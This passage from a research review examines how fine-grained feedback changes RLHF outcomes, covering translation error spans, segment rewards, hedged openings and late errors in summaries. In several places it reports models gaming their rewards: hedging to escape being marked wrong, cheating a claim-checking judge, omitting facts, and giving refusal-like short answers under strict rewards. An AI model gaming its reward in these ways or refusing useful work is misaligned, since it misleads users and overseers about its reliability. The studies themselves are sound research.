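$$R_j = P(y_1 \ldots y_{j-1}) - P(y_1 \ldots y_j)$$

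where $P$ is the toxicity of the text so far and $y_j$ is sentence $j$. When these rewards are added up, everything cancels except the first and last terms, so the total is a constant minus the toxicity of the whole text. Both versions therefore give out the same total, apart from a constant, and differ in where it arrives.

The researchers generated four continuations per prompt and averaged the toxicity of the worst one across prompts. This average fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with whole-response rewards and to 0.081 with sentence rewards, which also kept the text more fluent. The comparison was uneven because the researchers tuned the two versions separately and gave the sentence version a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model. They report that a weaker penalty lowers toxicity but also makes text less fluent. Since the sentence version produced more fluent text, the weaker penalty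 probably doesn't explain the result. The experiment is good evidence that identifying where the fault is helps, at least for continuations of up to 48 tokens, but the toxic sentences were located by a detector rather than a person.

### Correcting the faulty words

Marking a fault shows a model what to avoid but not what to write instead. In *RLHF-V*, another early study, Yu, Yao and colleagues (December 2023) had annotators correct false statements in a model's answers about images. They collected about 1,400 responses that averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Wrong objects made up 41% of the corrections, wrong positions 20% and wrong numbers 17%.

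Each response and its corrected version became a training pair. Yu and colleagues describe the difference between any winner and loser as the sum of three parts: the behavior people want, superficial habits that happen to accompany it, and random variation in wording. Pairing a response with its own correction removes most of the last two parts from the difference. If someone corrects the 81 in response B of the pens example to 91, neither version contains a hedge, so the model can't learn anything about hedges from the pair.

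The researchers also changed DPO so that corrected tokens counted more. They replaced the log-probability of a response with

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{t \in \text{unchanged}} \log p_t + \gamma \sum_{t \in \text{corrected}} \log p_t\right], \qquad N = n_{\text{unchanged}} + \gamma\, n_{\text{corrected}}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$, the two $n$ are numbers of tokens, and $\gamma$ is greater than 1. With $\gamma = 5$, five corrected tokens in a response of 100 would carry 21% of the weight instead of 5%.

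On a test of 146 questions that people checked, the share of responses with an invented object fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, a relative drop of 34.8%. The share was 37.7% for LLaVA-RLHF, a rival model trained on 10,000 ordinary preferences. Corrections may not account for all of the gap between the two, because LLaVA-RLHF started from a different model. Yu and colleagues also trained their model on a dataset of human answers to questions about images, which reduced invented content by itself, and stopped cropping the training images, since cropping can remove an object that the text mentions.

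Corrections also give the model the right answer, which may be missing from both of two flawed responses, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from knowing where the fault is. The same is true of the gain that CH-Wang and colleagues got from training on revisions.

### Deciding what to penalize inside a marked error

In *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (October 2024), Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues trained translation models directly on the error spans that professional translators had marked under the MQM scheme. The data contained about 28,000 translations from English to German and 31,000 from Chinese to English, all produced by other systems. On average, marked errors made up 11.0% of the tokens in a German translation and 13.6% in an English one.

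Their method, Training with Annotations, trains the model to imitate the text before the first error and lowers the probability of each marked error. It ignores correct text after an error, because that text follows a mistake the improved model should rarely make. In response B of the pens example, the model would learn to imitate everything before "81" and to avoid "81", but would learn nothing from the period. First-error labeling in mathematics also ignores what follows a mistake, but Training with Annotations still penalizes later errors if annotators marked them.

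A marked span usually contains some tokens that are fine. The researchers give the example of a system that wrote "a blessing in disguise" where the correct translation was "a blessing in adversity". The model's vocabulary splits "disguise" into "dis" and "guise". Once "dis" is on the page, "guise" is the right way to continue, so only "dis" deserves the blame. Instead of writing rules for such cases, the researchers apply the penalty to the probability of the whole span:

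$$L_{\text{span}} = -|w| \log\Big(1 - \prod_{t \in \text{span}} p_t\Big)$$

The weight $|w|$ is based on the points MQM subtracts for the error, which can be as low as 0.1 for minor punctuation. The product is the probability of writing the entire span, and the model can reduce it by making any one token unlikely.

The span penalty changes the least probable tokens most, because its gradient on a token's raw output score is proportional to $1 - p_t$. If "dis" has a probability of 0.1 and "guise", after "dis", has 0.99, the gradient is 90 times as large for "dis" as for "guise". Penalizing each token separately, with $-\log(1 - p_t)$, would make the gradient proportional to $p_t$. It would then be almost ten times as large for "guise" as for "dis", although "dis" is the token that should change more.

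The researchers added the parts of the method one at a time. The table gives scores from MetricX, an automatic measure on which lower is better.

| Training on the marked translations | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.203 | 4.938 |
| Imitate everything, errors included | 3.573 | 4.253 |
| Imitate only the text outside marked errors | 3.488 | 4.120 |
| Also penalize the marked errors | 3.325 | 4.088 |
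| Also ignore correct text after the first error | 2.944 | 4.091 |

For German, ignoring the text after an error produced 60% of the improvement over imitating everything. For Chinese, it made no difference, and most of the improvement came from no longer imitating the errors. Penalizing the errors helped in both languages but wasn't the largest source of improvement in either. Much of the benefit of knowing where a fault is may therefore come from knowing what not to imitate. This matters less for a chatbot that learns from its own responses, because reinforcement learning doesn't imitate a losing response.

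DPO on pairs built from the same translations scored 3.792 on MetricX for German, worse than imitating everything. For Chinese it scored 4.072, about the same as the full method, but it did much worse on a second automatic measure, COMET. COMET is a useful check because, unlike MetricX, it was not trained on these translators' marks. In both languages, the full method scored better on COMET than either DPO or imitating everything.

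### Finding segments with an ordinary preference dataset

In most preference datasets, nobody marked where the fault was. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, January 2025) shows how to get scores for short pieces of text from such data. The method uses only the label for the whole response, whereas process reward models learn from a label on each step.

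The first stage cuts each response into segments. A language model's next token is usually harder to predict at the start of a phrase than in the middle of one. The researchers measured the model's uncertainty by entropy and started a new segment wherever it exceeded 1.75. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual, this threshold is about the uncertainty of a choice among six equally likely tokens.

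Next, a reward model scores each segment, and the response's score is the average of its segment scores. Training adjusts the model until these averages predict which response won. Finally, during reinforcement learning, the researchers adjust each segment's score for the average and spread of scores at that position in a response, then split it evenly among the segment's tokens.

This procedure doesn't identify what a judge disliked. A segment gets a low score if similar segments appeared more often in losing responses, whether or not they caused the losses. If weaker responses in the data tended to open with "I may be wrong, but", that phrase could get a low score even if every judge had ignored it.

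The researchers compared different units using the same preference data. The table shows two models' win rates in percent, as judged by an AI model. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length.

| Unit that gets a score | Phi-3-mini, AlpacaEval | Phi-3-mini, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.9 | 25.1 | 16.3 | 10.4 |
| Whole response | 27.1 | 31.3 | 21.2 | 18.7 |
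| Text between punctuation marks | 25.6 | 32.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Segment | 31.1 | 34.0 | 25.1 | 30.4 |
| Token | 27.8 | 27.2 | 23.8 | 26.0 |

Scoring segments worked best throughout. With Phi-3-mini, scoring the text between punctuation marks gave mixed results compared with scoring whole responses, and produced the longest answers. Scoring tokens lowered that model's Arena-Hard score by four points but helped Llama considerably, so smaller units aren't always worse. The researchers attribute the weakness of token scores to the way tokens split words. In their examples, the token-level model gave some letters of "meditation" a high score and the rest a lower one. A fragment means little without the text that follows, which the reward model doesn't have when it scores the fragment.

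The segment scores also depended on the adjustment for position. Without it, Phi-3-mini scored between 17.3 and 20.3 on AlpacaEval, depending on the replacement, well below the 27.1 it reached with whole-response scores. A developer who tried segment scores with a standard adjustment could reasonably have concluded that they don't work.

### Sentences first, then tokens

*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, July 2026) argues that a noisy judgment about a whole response can't show precisely which tokens are at fault. Its method divides the score among sentences, then makes limited adjustments within each one. It uses an existing reward model and needs no new labels.

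The algorithm replaces each sentence with several alternatives and records how each replacement changes the reward model's score and the sentence's meaning, represented as a list of numbers. From these pairs of changes, it estimates an influence vector $v_i$ for sentence $i$, which describes how the score changes with the sentence's meaning.

A formula from bargaining theory then divides the total score. It maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the sentences' "utilities" $u_i$, which measure how far each sentence's influence points in a direction shared by all of them. Because the logarithm falls steeply near zero, no sentence ends up with almost nothing. Sentence $i$ gets

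$$r_i = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j} R$$

where $R$ is the score of the whole response. In the simplest case, where the influence vectors are unrelated to each other, $u_i$ works out to be the length of $v_i$. If five sentences have influences of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 and the response has a score of −1, the first gets −0.5 and the others −0.125 each.

A small neural network gives every token in a sentence a positive weight, and each token receives a share of the sentence's score proportional to its weight. The network learns these weights during reinforcement learning, without any labels for tokens.

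This procedure changes one sentence and observes the effect on the reward model, much like a causal experiment, but a reward model can penalize features that no judge minded. All the shares are positive, so every sentence in a response with a negative score gets some blame. A correct and important sentence may even get the most, because the size of its influence doesn't show whether it helped or hurt. The researchers want to avoid concentrating the score on one sentence. Spreading it out makes training steadier but is a poor way to single out a fault.

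In tests with the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, GPT-4o-mini preferred the method's responses in about 53% of comparisons and those from ordinary RLHF in 36.5%. The full method's lead was at least as wide over a version that divided scores only among sentences (54.5% to 35.4%), so by this measure, dividing scores among sentences did little for quality without the adjustment within sentences. When a reward model judged the responses instead, the full method led the sentence-only version by only 49.5% to 44.6%.

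GPT-4o-mini preferred the full method to the version that divided scores only within sentences, by about 49% to 42%. That version was also less stable early in training, especially with larger updates. The researchers report that token-level methods can collapse at high learning rates. These results fit their argument that assigning blame very precisely amplifies noise, though training that collapses at one learning rate may be stable at a lower one.

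### Matching each reward to its tokens

Many models now learn from several automatic checks at once. For example, a program might check that a database query has the right format, runs, and returns the right result. Group methods usually spread the reward from each check over the whole response. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a way to assign each reward mainly to the tokens it concerns.

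After a model has written a response, the algorithm gives it a prompt with the information behind every check, such as the required format, the database's error message and the correct query. It runs the model over the same response again and records the probabilities for each next token. Then it removes the information behind one check and repeats the process. If the probabilities at a token change a lot, that token is probably relevant to the check. The change, $q_t$, runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. The token's share of the reward is multiplied by

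$$w_t = (1 - \beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_t}{\bar{q}}$$

where $\bar{q}$ is the average change over the response and $\beta$, which was 0.5 in the main experiments, sets how much of the reward follows relevance. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the constant in DPO.) The weights average 1, so the total stays the same.

If all the change fell on the five faulty tokens in the 100-token response, each would get a weight of 10.5 and every other token 0.5. The faulty tokens would then receive 52.5% of the penalty, compared with 5% if it were spread evenly. In real cases, the change is less concentrated. When a response correctly ended with a required phrase, one model placed 39.6% of the change on that phrase, which made up 4.4% of the tokens. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the phrase gets 22% of the credit.

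The method located failures less well. When the same model broke a requirement, only 17.7% of the change fell on the part of the response that the program checks, which made up 9.5% of the tokens. That raises that part's share of the penalty from 9.5% to only 13.6%. However, the method can locate an omission. If a response lacked required quotation marks, the change moved to the first token, where the opening mark should have been.

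The method improved average accuracy on database queries by 1.3 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 1.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with spreading the same rewards evenly. On IFBench, a test of following instructions with unfamiliar requirements, the gains were 2.4 and 3.2 points. The IFBench results varied by about two points between training runs, so those gains are less certain than the larger model's gain on database queries. In a task where models call software tools, with only two rewards, final accuracy hardly changed, but the model learned the format much sooner, using it correctly in 97% of test cases after ten training steps, compared with 2% when the rewards were spread evenly.

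No judge took part in this work. The method needs a written description of what each check looks for, and ordinary preference labels don't include one. An annotator's written reason might work instead, which would be easy to test on datasets that already include reasons. But if the annotator made up the reason, the penalty would fall on the wrong words.

### Comparisons that change only the location

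More detailed feedback usually comes with more of something else, such as labels, categories, corrected text or training pairs, but a few comparisons hold most of these equal.

Zhai and colleagues ran the strictest test. They shuffled the token weights among positions in the response, keeping the rewards and the sizes of the adjustments the same, so only the locations were wrong. Average accuracy on database queries fell from 73.2% to 71.0%, slightly below the 71.6% from spreading the weight evenly. When they used one set of weights for all three rewards, accuracy was 72.6%. About two-thirds of the gain over even weighting therefore came from finding the tokens that mattered to any of the checks, and the rest came from matching each check to its own tokens.

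Yin and colleagues tested whether the placement of scores mattered by giving their segment reward model's average score only at the end of each response. Phi-3-mini's AlpacaEval result fell from 31.1 to 27.2, about the same as with an ordinary reward model. So the segment model was no better at judging whole responses, and the gain came from where its scores were placed. They also tried the reverse, using an ordinary reward model to score segments. The result was 14.4, worse than with no training, so a model trained to judge complete responses can't simply be used to score parts of them.

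Among the studies in which people located the faults, Zhang and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison. One version of their training used the error spans that translators had marked. The other reduced those marks to a yes-or-no label for each translation, imitated the translations without errors, and penalized each of the others as a whole. Both versions also used human reference translations. The marked spans gave a better MetricX score for German (2.882 against 3.158, where lower is better), but the scores for Chinese were too close to distinguish (3.965 and 3.993). A simpler method, which discarded every translation with an error and imitated the rest, scored 2.950 for German and 4.004 for Chinese. Knowing where each error was therefore helped in German, but most of the improvement was possible without it.

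In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of location separately from that of categories, using GPT-4o instead of human annotators. GPT-4o scored every sentence in a preference dataset on helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. Trained on the same questions and responses with each method, a 7-billion-parameter model won 29.4% of Arena-Hard comparisons after ordinary DPO, 29.8% with a helpfulness score for each sentence, and 30.3% with all five scores. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, which is larger than the differences between them. Even a reliable gain couldn't be attributed to location alone, because the sentence scores also contain GPT-4o's opinions about quality, which the original labels don't.

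None of these studies compares a model trained on people's marks with one trained on an algorithm's guesses about the same responses. Researchers could do this with the translation data. In separate training runs, they could penalize the spans that translators marked, spans chosen by an algorithm, and spans chosen at random, while keeping the length of the spans and the number and severity of errors the same. The algorithm's choices might differ greatly from the translators'. When Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, mark translation errors, only 14% of the text it marked was also marked by human annotators, and it found 29% of what they had marked. Current models would probably do better. Human annotators also disagree with each other about spans, so a low match doesn't prove that the algorithm's locations would be worse for training.

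## Hedged openings: whether feedback on the whole response produces them

Whole-response feedback could plausibly make a model more or less likely to open with a hedge. Suppose judges punish confident mistakes. If the feedback doesn't show which claim was wrong, the model can't learn to doubt that claim in particular, but it can learn to begin with "I may be wrong, but", which qualifies everything that follows. The reading traces suggest that many judges read openings most closely. If those judges also dislike hedges, the same kind of feedback would instead teach the model to drop the opening hedge, even when an answer needs one.

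For short factual answers, most of the evidence favors the second prediction. But in image description, training on whole-response labels has made a model hedge more. The result seems to depend mainly on how judges react to hedges, and nobody has cleanly tested how much it matters whether feedback covers the whole response or smaller parts of it.

### When a hedge pays

Suppose an opening hedge lowers a response's score by $c$ if every claim is right, and raises it by $g$ if at least one is wrong. If the response has $n$ claims, each right with probability $p$ independently of the others, the hedge pays on average when

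$$(1 - p^n)\,g > p^n c$$

When $g = c$, an opening hedge raises the expected score if the response is more likely than not to contain a mistake. A model that is 95% sure of a single claim should state it plainly. But a response with 14 such claims has only a 49% chance of being entirely right, so an opening hedge would help. If each claim had its own feedback, the model would gain nothing by hedging any of them. Whole-response feedback can therefore encourage general hedges in long answers, but only if $g$ is positive, meaning that judges score a hedged mistake higher than a confident one.

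*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) shows that feedback on the whole answer can teach a model caution when the scoring favors it. The researchers gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 50% when $\lambda$ is 1 and 75% when it is 3. Changing $\lambda$ produced models with different attitudes to risk. But the researchers chose these rewards, and ordinary judges and reward models may not reward caution at all. Declining to answer is also more drastic than hedging.

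### How reward models score hedged openings

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested a public reward model from OpenAssistant by giving it questions such as "What is the capital of X?" followed by only the beginning of an answer, such as "I think it's". Across 183 question-answer pairs using 30 common openings, plain openings scored 4.03 on average. Openings with strengtheners, which express certainty, scored 0.82, and those with weakeners, which express uncertainty, scored −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a plain opening would therefore beat a weakened one more than 99% of the time and a strengthened one 96% of the time. However, none of these responses contained an answer, and a reward model may score unfinished sentences oddly.

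The reward model's scores don't simply track how much people trust each kind of opening. In a separate experiment, 25 people saw similar openings and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on the answer for 89% of strengthened openings, 86% of plain ones and 10% of weakened ones. People trusted plain and strengthened openings about equally, but the reward model scored them very differently. The 10% figure isn't evidence that people dislike weakened openings either, since a hedge is meant to make people check an uncertain answer.

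In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested complete answers on five reward models, including the one Zhou and colleagues had used. They compared the openings "The answer is" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", keeping the answer the same. They argue that a reward model that can do the task should ideally rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one.

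All five models instead preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, so $g$ was negative and an opening hedge could be expected to hurt a response however likely it was to be wrong. Hedging the correct answer also reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. Only the opening changed, so the hedge must have caused the drop.

The researchers could remove much of the penalty without retraining. For each text, a reward model computes a list of numbers, $h$, from which it derives the score. They averaged these lists for hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct answers, and scaled the difference to length 1 to get a direction $d$. They then removed that direction from every text:

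$$h' = h - (d \cdot h)\,d$$

After this correction, the reward models' accuracy fell less when the correct answer was hedged. They still preferred direct answers on questions they got right when neither answer was hedged, but now preferred hedged answers on questions they got wrong. Their average accuracy on a broader test, RewardBench2, stayed at 70.1%. Fein and colleagues didn't use the corrected scores to train a language model, so it is unknown whether training on them would change how a model opens its answers.

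### Whether people dislike hedges

Zhou and colleagues looked for the source of the penalty in four preference datasets used to train the OpenAssistant model. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, annotators chose texts with weakeners 8% less often than texts with strengtheners and 9% less often than plain texts. The researchers conclude that people are biased against uncertainty but not toward certainty.

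This conclusion is less certain than the reward-model results. Annotators also favored plain texts over strengthened ones by 9%, so weakeners did no worse than strengtheners when each was compared with plain text. One of the four datasets is synthetic, judging by its name, so its labels may not be human choices. The analysis also counted markers anywhere in the text, not just in openings.

A bigger problem is that hedged answers are more often wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) found that 64.0% of hedged factual answers from five open-weight models were wrong, compared with 40.2% of the others. At these error rates, a judge who cared only about correctness and broke ties at random would choose the unhedged answer about 62% of the time. A difference as small as the one Zhou and colleagues found could therefore come entirely from hedged answers being wrong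 more often.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) avoids this problem by adding markers to answers without changing whether they are correct. In one part of its test set, EMBER, a judge compares a single answer with a reference answer, and in another the judge picks the correct response from a pair. The table shows the accuracy of five AI judges. The first two columns cover correct answers by GPT-4, and the other three cover pairs.

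| AI judge | Single answer, no hedge | Single answer, hedged | Pair, no hedges | Pair, only correct response hedged | Pair, only wrong response hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% | 94.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% | 95.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% | 94.9% |
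| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% | 96.2% |

When comparing two responses, every judge penalized hedges, and the penalty could outweigh a real difference in quality. With Llama-3-70B as judge, GPT-4o's responses beat a weaker model's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses.

The markers barely changed people's accuracy. Nine annotators, three for each version, judged 100 single answers against a reference. They were right 87.3% of the time with no markers, 87.3% with strengtheners and 87.0% with weakeners, a difference of one judgment in 300. GPT-4o's accuracy on all the single answers, right and wrong, fell from about 90% to 80% when the answers were hedged.

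The human and AI results therefore differ, but the people were judging correctness rather than preference. They had the right answer in front of them, so they could ignore the hedge. A person choosing between two chatbot responses usually has no reference answer and may reasonably treat a hedge as a warning. The sample is also too small to rule out a bias of a few percentage points. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers who had to look up facts themselves reported more errors in cautious responses.

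### Training that increased hedging

*Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, reports the opposite pattern. The researchers rewrote 96 answers, changing "there is" to "there appears to be", for example, and adding the opening "Based on the visual information in the image" and a closing sentence of filler. All three AI judges, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, scored the rewritten answers higher, by 0.17 to 0.20 points on averages between 2.1 and 2.4. The experiment doesn't show whether the hedges, the opening or the filler raised the scores.

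Among pairs of similar length in a preference dataset labeled by an earlier model, GPT-4V, preferred responses contained 2,664 hedges and rejected ones 1,794, a ratio of 1.48. After DPO on such labels, a 7-billion-parameter model produced 2.3 times as many hedges across three tests. That total isn't adjusted for answer length, but on one test the share of answers with at least one hedge rose from 11% to 55%.

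This hedging looks more like a way to avoid being marked wrong. A judge can easily fault "there is a dog" if the image shows a cat, but "there appears to be a dog" is harder to call false. However, many of these hedges qualify particular claims rather than open the response, and the count includes words such as "suggests" and "indicates".

The same researchers also labeled whole responses another way, by the share of the content each response activated inside the model that the image also activated. Preferred and rejected responses then contained almost equal numbers of hedges, with a ratio of 1.02. Both methods label only the whole response, so whether such coarse feedback favors hedges depends on what the judge rewards.

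*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) demonstrates the last step, from reward to behavior. When the researchers added a spurious bonus for hedging to the reward, the model learned to hedge excessively. Grouping the scores into coarser levels reduced the hedging. Because the demonstration uses a single prompt and an artificial bonus, it shows that a reward can make a model hedge, but not that ordinary rewards do.

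Whatever the judge's reaction, the opening is a likely place for the change to show, since training alters the first few tokens most.

### Playing safe by saying less

A model can also avoid mistakes by leaving things out, which counting hedges would not reveal. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) comes closest to testing whether finer feedback prevents this. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write detailed image captions. In one version, an AI judge scored the whole caption from 0 to 10. In the other, the judge listed individual differences from a reference caption, checked each against the image, and counted the errors.

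With whole-caption scores, invented details fell quickly, but the captions became much shorter and omitted more facts. Claim-by-claim judging kept the captions longer and let the researchers choose a better balance between invented details and omissions. This supports the idea that vague feedback encourages caution, although here the caution led to omitted facts rather than hedging.

The experiment can't show whether feedback on the whole response produces hedged openings. Both versions give the whole caption one score, so they differ in how the judge reaches that score, not in which tokens receive it. The researchers also expected hedging to be a way to cheat the claim-by-claim judge, so they told that judge to count a hedge as an error when the image was clear, and reduced the reward further when a caption used too many phrases such as "possibly" or "might be". Because of this extra penalty,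 a drop in hedging would be weak evidence about the effect of finer feedback.

Detailed checking can make a model overcautious. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), a reward that required every claim to have support pushed models toward short answers resembling refusals, because a model could earn the reward by making only high-confidence claims. The researchers responded by rewarding useful content as well as penalizing unsupported claims.

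### A hedge in the right place

In the pens example, "I may be wrong, but" casts doubt on all of response A, though everything in it is right. The same words just before "96 − 5 = 81" in response B would show the reader which step to check. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, measured how much placement matters, using recordings of a puzzle game. In each game, a human described a puzzle piece, and an AI model picked one and reported its choice. Participants, who couldn't see the model's board, read the exchange and said whether they would accept the move.

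In all conditions, the model's message described the chosen piece precisely. One group of 42 people saw these messages without added hedges. A second group saw hedges on 36 moves that the researchers knew were wrong, about half of all the wrong moves. A third group saw the same hedges on moves where the model's estimates showed high uncertainty. Of these moves, 29 were wrong and 13 were correct. The table shows how acceptance changed from the first group to each of the others.

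| Moves | Hedges only on known errors | Hedges based on the model's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hedged | 59% to 34% | 57% to 41% |
| Correct, hedged | none | 87% to 49% |
| Wrong, not hedged | 51% to 37% | 56% to 62% |
| Correct, not hedged | 79% to 74% | 69% to 72% |

Hedges on known errors clearly helped people reject wrong moves, and the small drop in how often they accepted correct moves could be due to chance. The model's own hedges flagged some errors but also put people off correct moves. The drop from 87% to 49% is large, but it is based on only 13 moves, and the researchers report it without a significance test. People in the first group accepted correct moves 21.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. This gap grew to 37.3 points with accurately placed hedges and narrowed to 10.0 points with the model's own hedges, though the narrowing could be due to chance.

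These hedges applied to separate moves, not to claims within one response, and accepting a move isn't the same as preferring a response. But a hedge at the start of a long answer covers both right and wrong claims, so it probably has a similar drawback to a hedge on a correct move. Judges who mark down a general hedge may therefore be objecting to its vagueness and might welcome a specific one.

A whole-response score can reflect whether a response specifies what it is uncertain about, if the rater looks for this. The honesty scale in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) distinguishes a response that expresses uncertainty "without specifying the exact area of doubt" from one that identifies its possible mistakes. However, the model being trained receives only the score.

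### How often models hedge

If feedback on whole responses commonly taught models to hedge in general, models trained on it should hedge often. Zhou and colleagues asked models from 2023 and earlier to express their confidence, and compared the answers of models before and after RLHF. After RLHF, the models went from using more weakeners than strengtheners to using more strengtheners. This fits the prediction that feedback removes hedges, though the RLHF models had also undergone other kinds of training. When models weren't asked to express confidence, only 5% of answers contained either kind of marker.

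More recent models hedge somewhat more, at least on difficult questions. In May 2026, Sadi and colleagues gave five models 142 factual questions, each in a clear version and a version missing a key detail. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones, or about 17% of all attempted answers. The share of wrong answers left unhedged ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. The researchers asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging.

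Those figures count hedges anywhere in the answer, but one result concerns openings. When the models answered a question with a missing detail, they stated an assumption or pointed out the gap before answering in only 27 of 471 cases (5.7%). Hedging was warranted, since 52% of these answers were wrong. In about a third of cases, though, the models asked for clarification or declined instead of answering.

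Other measurements come from narrower settings:

- In the puzzle game, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 used general hedges less than 1% of the time. They asked for clarification more often, on 3.5% to 16.7% of turns when they saw the puzzle as an image.
- *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found no hedges in the refusals of 16 models. Explanatory prefaces appeared in 12% of refusals by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 7% by the later Claude Sonnet 4.6.
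- In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people trying to persuade others used hedging terms about 40% more often than language models did.

None of these studies measures how often current models begin ordinary answers with a hedge, a disclaimer or praise, and no published survey seems to. The low rates are evidence against the idea that current training generally produces hedged openings, but it may still produce them in long answers or on subjects such as medicine and law, where a mistake can have serious consequences.

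### Varying only the unit of feedback

No published experiment seems to have varied the unit of feedback and then counted hedged openings. Researchers could start with one model and a set of long factual answers in which annotators have marked every false claim. They would train three copies with the same total penalty, applied to the whole response for the first, to the sentences containing errors for the second, and to the exact spans of the errors for the third. A fourth copy would get the span penalties in random places, to separate the effect of precise location from the effect of concentrating the penalty on a few tokens.

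The answers would also need hedges that don't predict errors. Researchers could add the same opening hedge to a randomly chosen half of the correct answers and half of the flawed ones. In one version, the labels would not depend on the hedges. In another, human judges would score the answers as they normally do, which would show whether any dislike of hedges outweighs the protection hedges give when an answer is wrong.

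Researchers would mainly measure how often each copy's new answers begin with a hedge, on questions with few claims and on questions with many. If general hedges protect against penalties that don't identify the fault, the copy trained on whole-response feedback should open with them more often than the other copies, especially in long answers. If feedback mainly reflects judges' dislike of hedging, that copy should hedge less under ordinary human scoring. Researchers would also have to record length, omissions and refusals, because a model that avoids penalties by saying less might not hedge at all. If about 17% of answers began with a hedge, researchers would need roughly 1,000 answers from each copy to detect a difference of five percentage points, and several training runs to check that the difference wasn't an accident of one run.

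## Late errors: whether coarse feedback lets them through

Feedback on whole responses might also affect where models make mistakes. Annotators often skip the end of a response, so a fault there may rarely make the response lose a comparison. Preference training would then do little to remove late errors, meaning mistakes in the last part of a response or the last steps of a solution.

Errors become more common toward the end of many long texts. Experiments suggest causes other than feedback, and at least one model showed the pattern without any preference training. The idea that coarse feedback during training lets late errors through has not been tested.

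### Errors in long summaries

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, asked four language models to summarize Wikipedia articles of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They requested short summaries of 100 to 200 words and long ones about 30% as long as the article. A language model split each summary sentence into atomic facts, statements with one piece of information each. Another model checked each fact against the article, one part at a time, and scored the best support it found from 0 to 1. The researchers divided each summary into five equal parts and averaged the scores in each part. The table shows the results for long summaries, averaged over the eight article lengths.

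| Model | First fifth | Second fifth | Third fifth | Fourth fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Three of the four models did worst in the last fifth. Llama's score stayed level and then dropped at the end, while GPT-4o mini's fell steadily from the beginning, so only Llama had a problem specific to endings. On scientific papers and government reports, Llama's last fifth also scored below the average of the rest at every length.

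The researchers say the drop is more severe in long summaries, but their figures support this for only two models. The gap between the last fifth and the average of the other four grew from 6.6 to 8.3 points for Llama and from 5.3 to 7.2 for Qwen. It shrank from 9.7 to 8.4 for GPT-4o mini and from 4.8 to 0.7 for Mistral.

The scoring method may exaggerate the drop. A closing sentence often draws a general conclusion from the whole article, and if no single passage supports it, it will get a low score even if it is accurate. The researchers compared Llama's summaries of news articles with human-written ones. Scores for the human summaries dipped in the middle and recovered at the end, while Llama's fell below 0.6. This suggests that not all summaries show the drop, though the human ones in this dataset are mostly lists of highlights, which rarely end with a general conclusion.

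Yang and colleagues also tested four possible remedies on long summaries of 7,000-token articles:

| Method | Average of first four fifths | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no remedy | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Summarize sections separately, then merge | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Sparse attention, which skips part of the input to save computing | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| LongWriter, a Llama model trained to write long texts | 0.77 | 0.70 |
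| Adjust word choice to give the source more weight | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Summarizing the sections separately almost removed the drop. Giving the source more weight improved everything except the ending, so the gap grew. The researchers suspect that as a summary gets longer, models rely more on what they have already written and less on the article. Their evidence is mainly that Llama showed both this shift and the drop, while Mistral showed neither clearly, but the two models can differ in many other ways that might explain the result.

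### Running out of reliable facts

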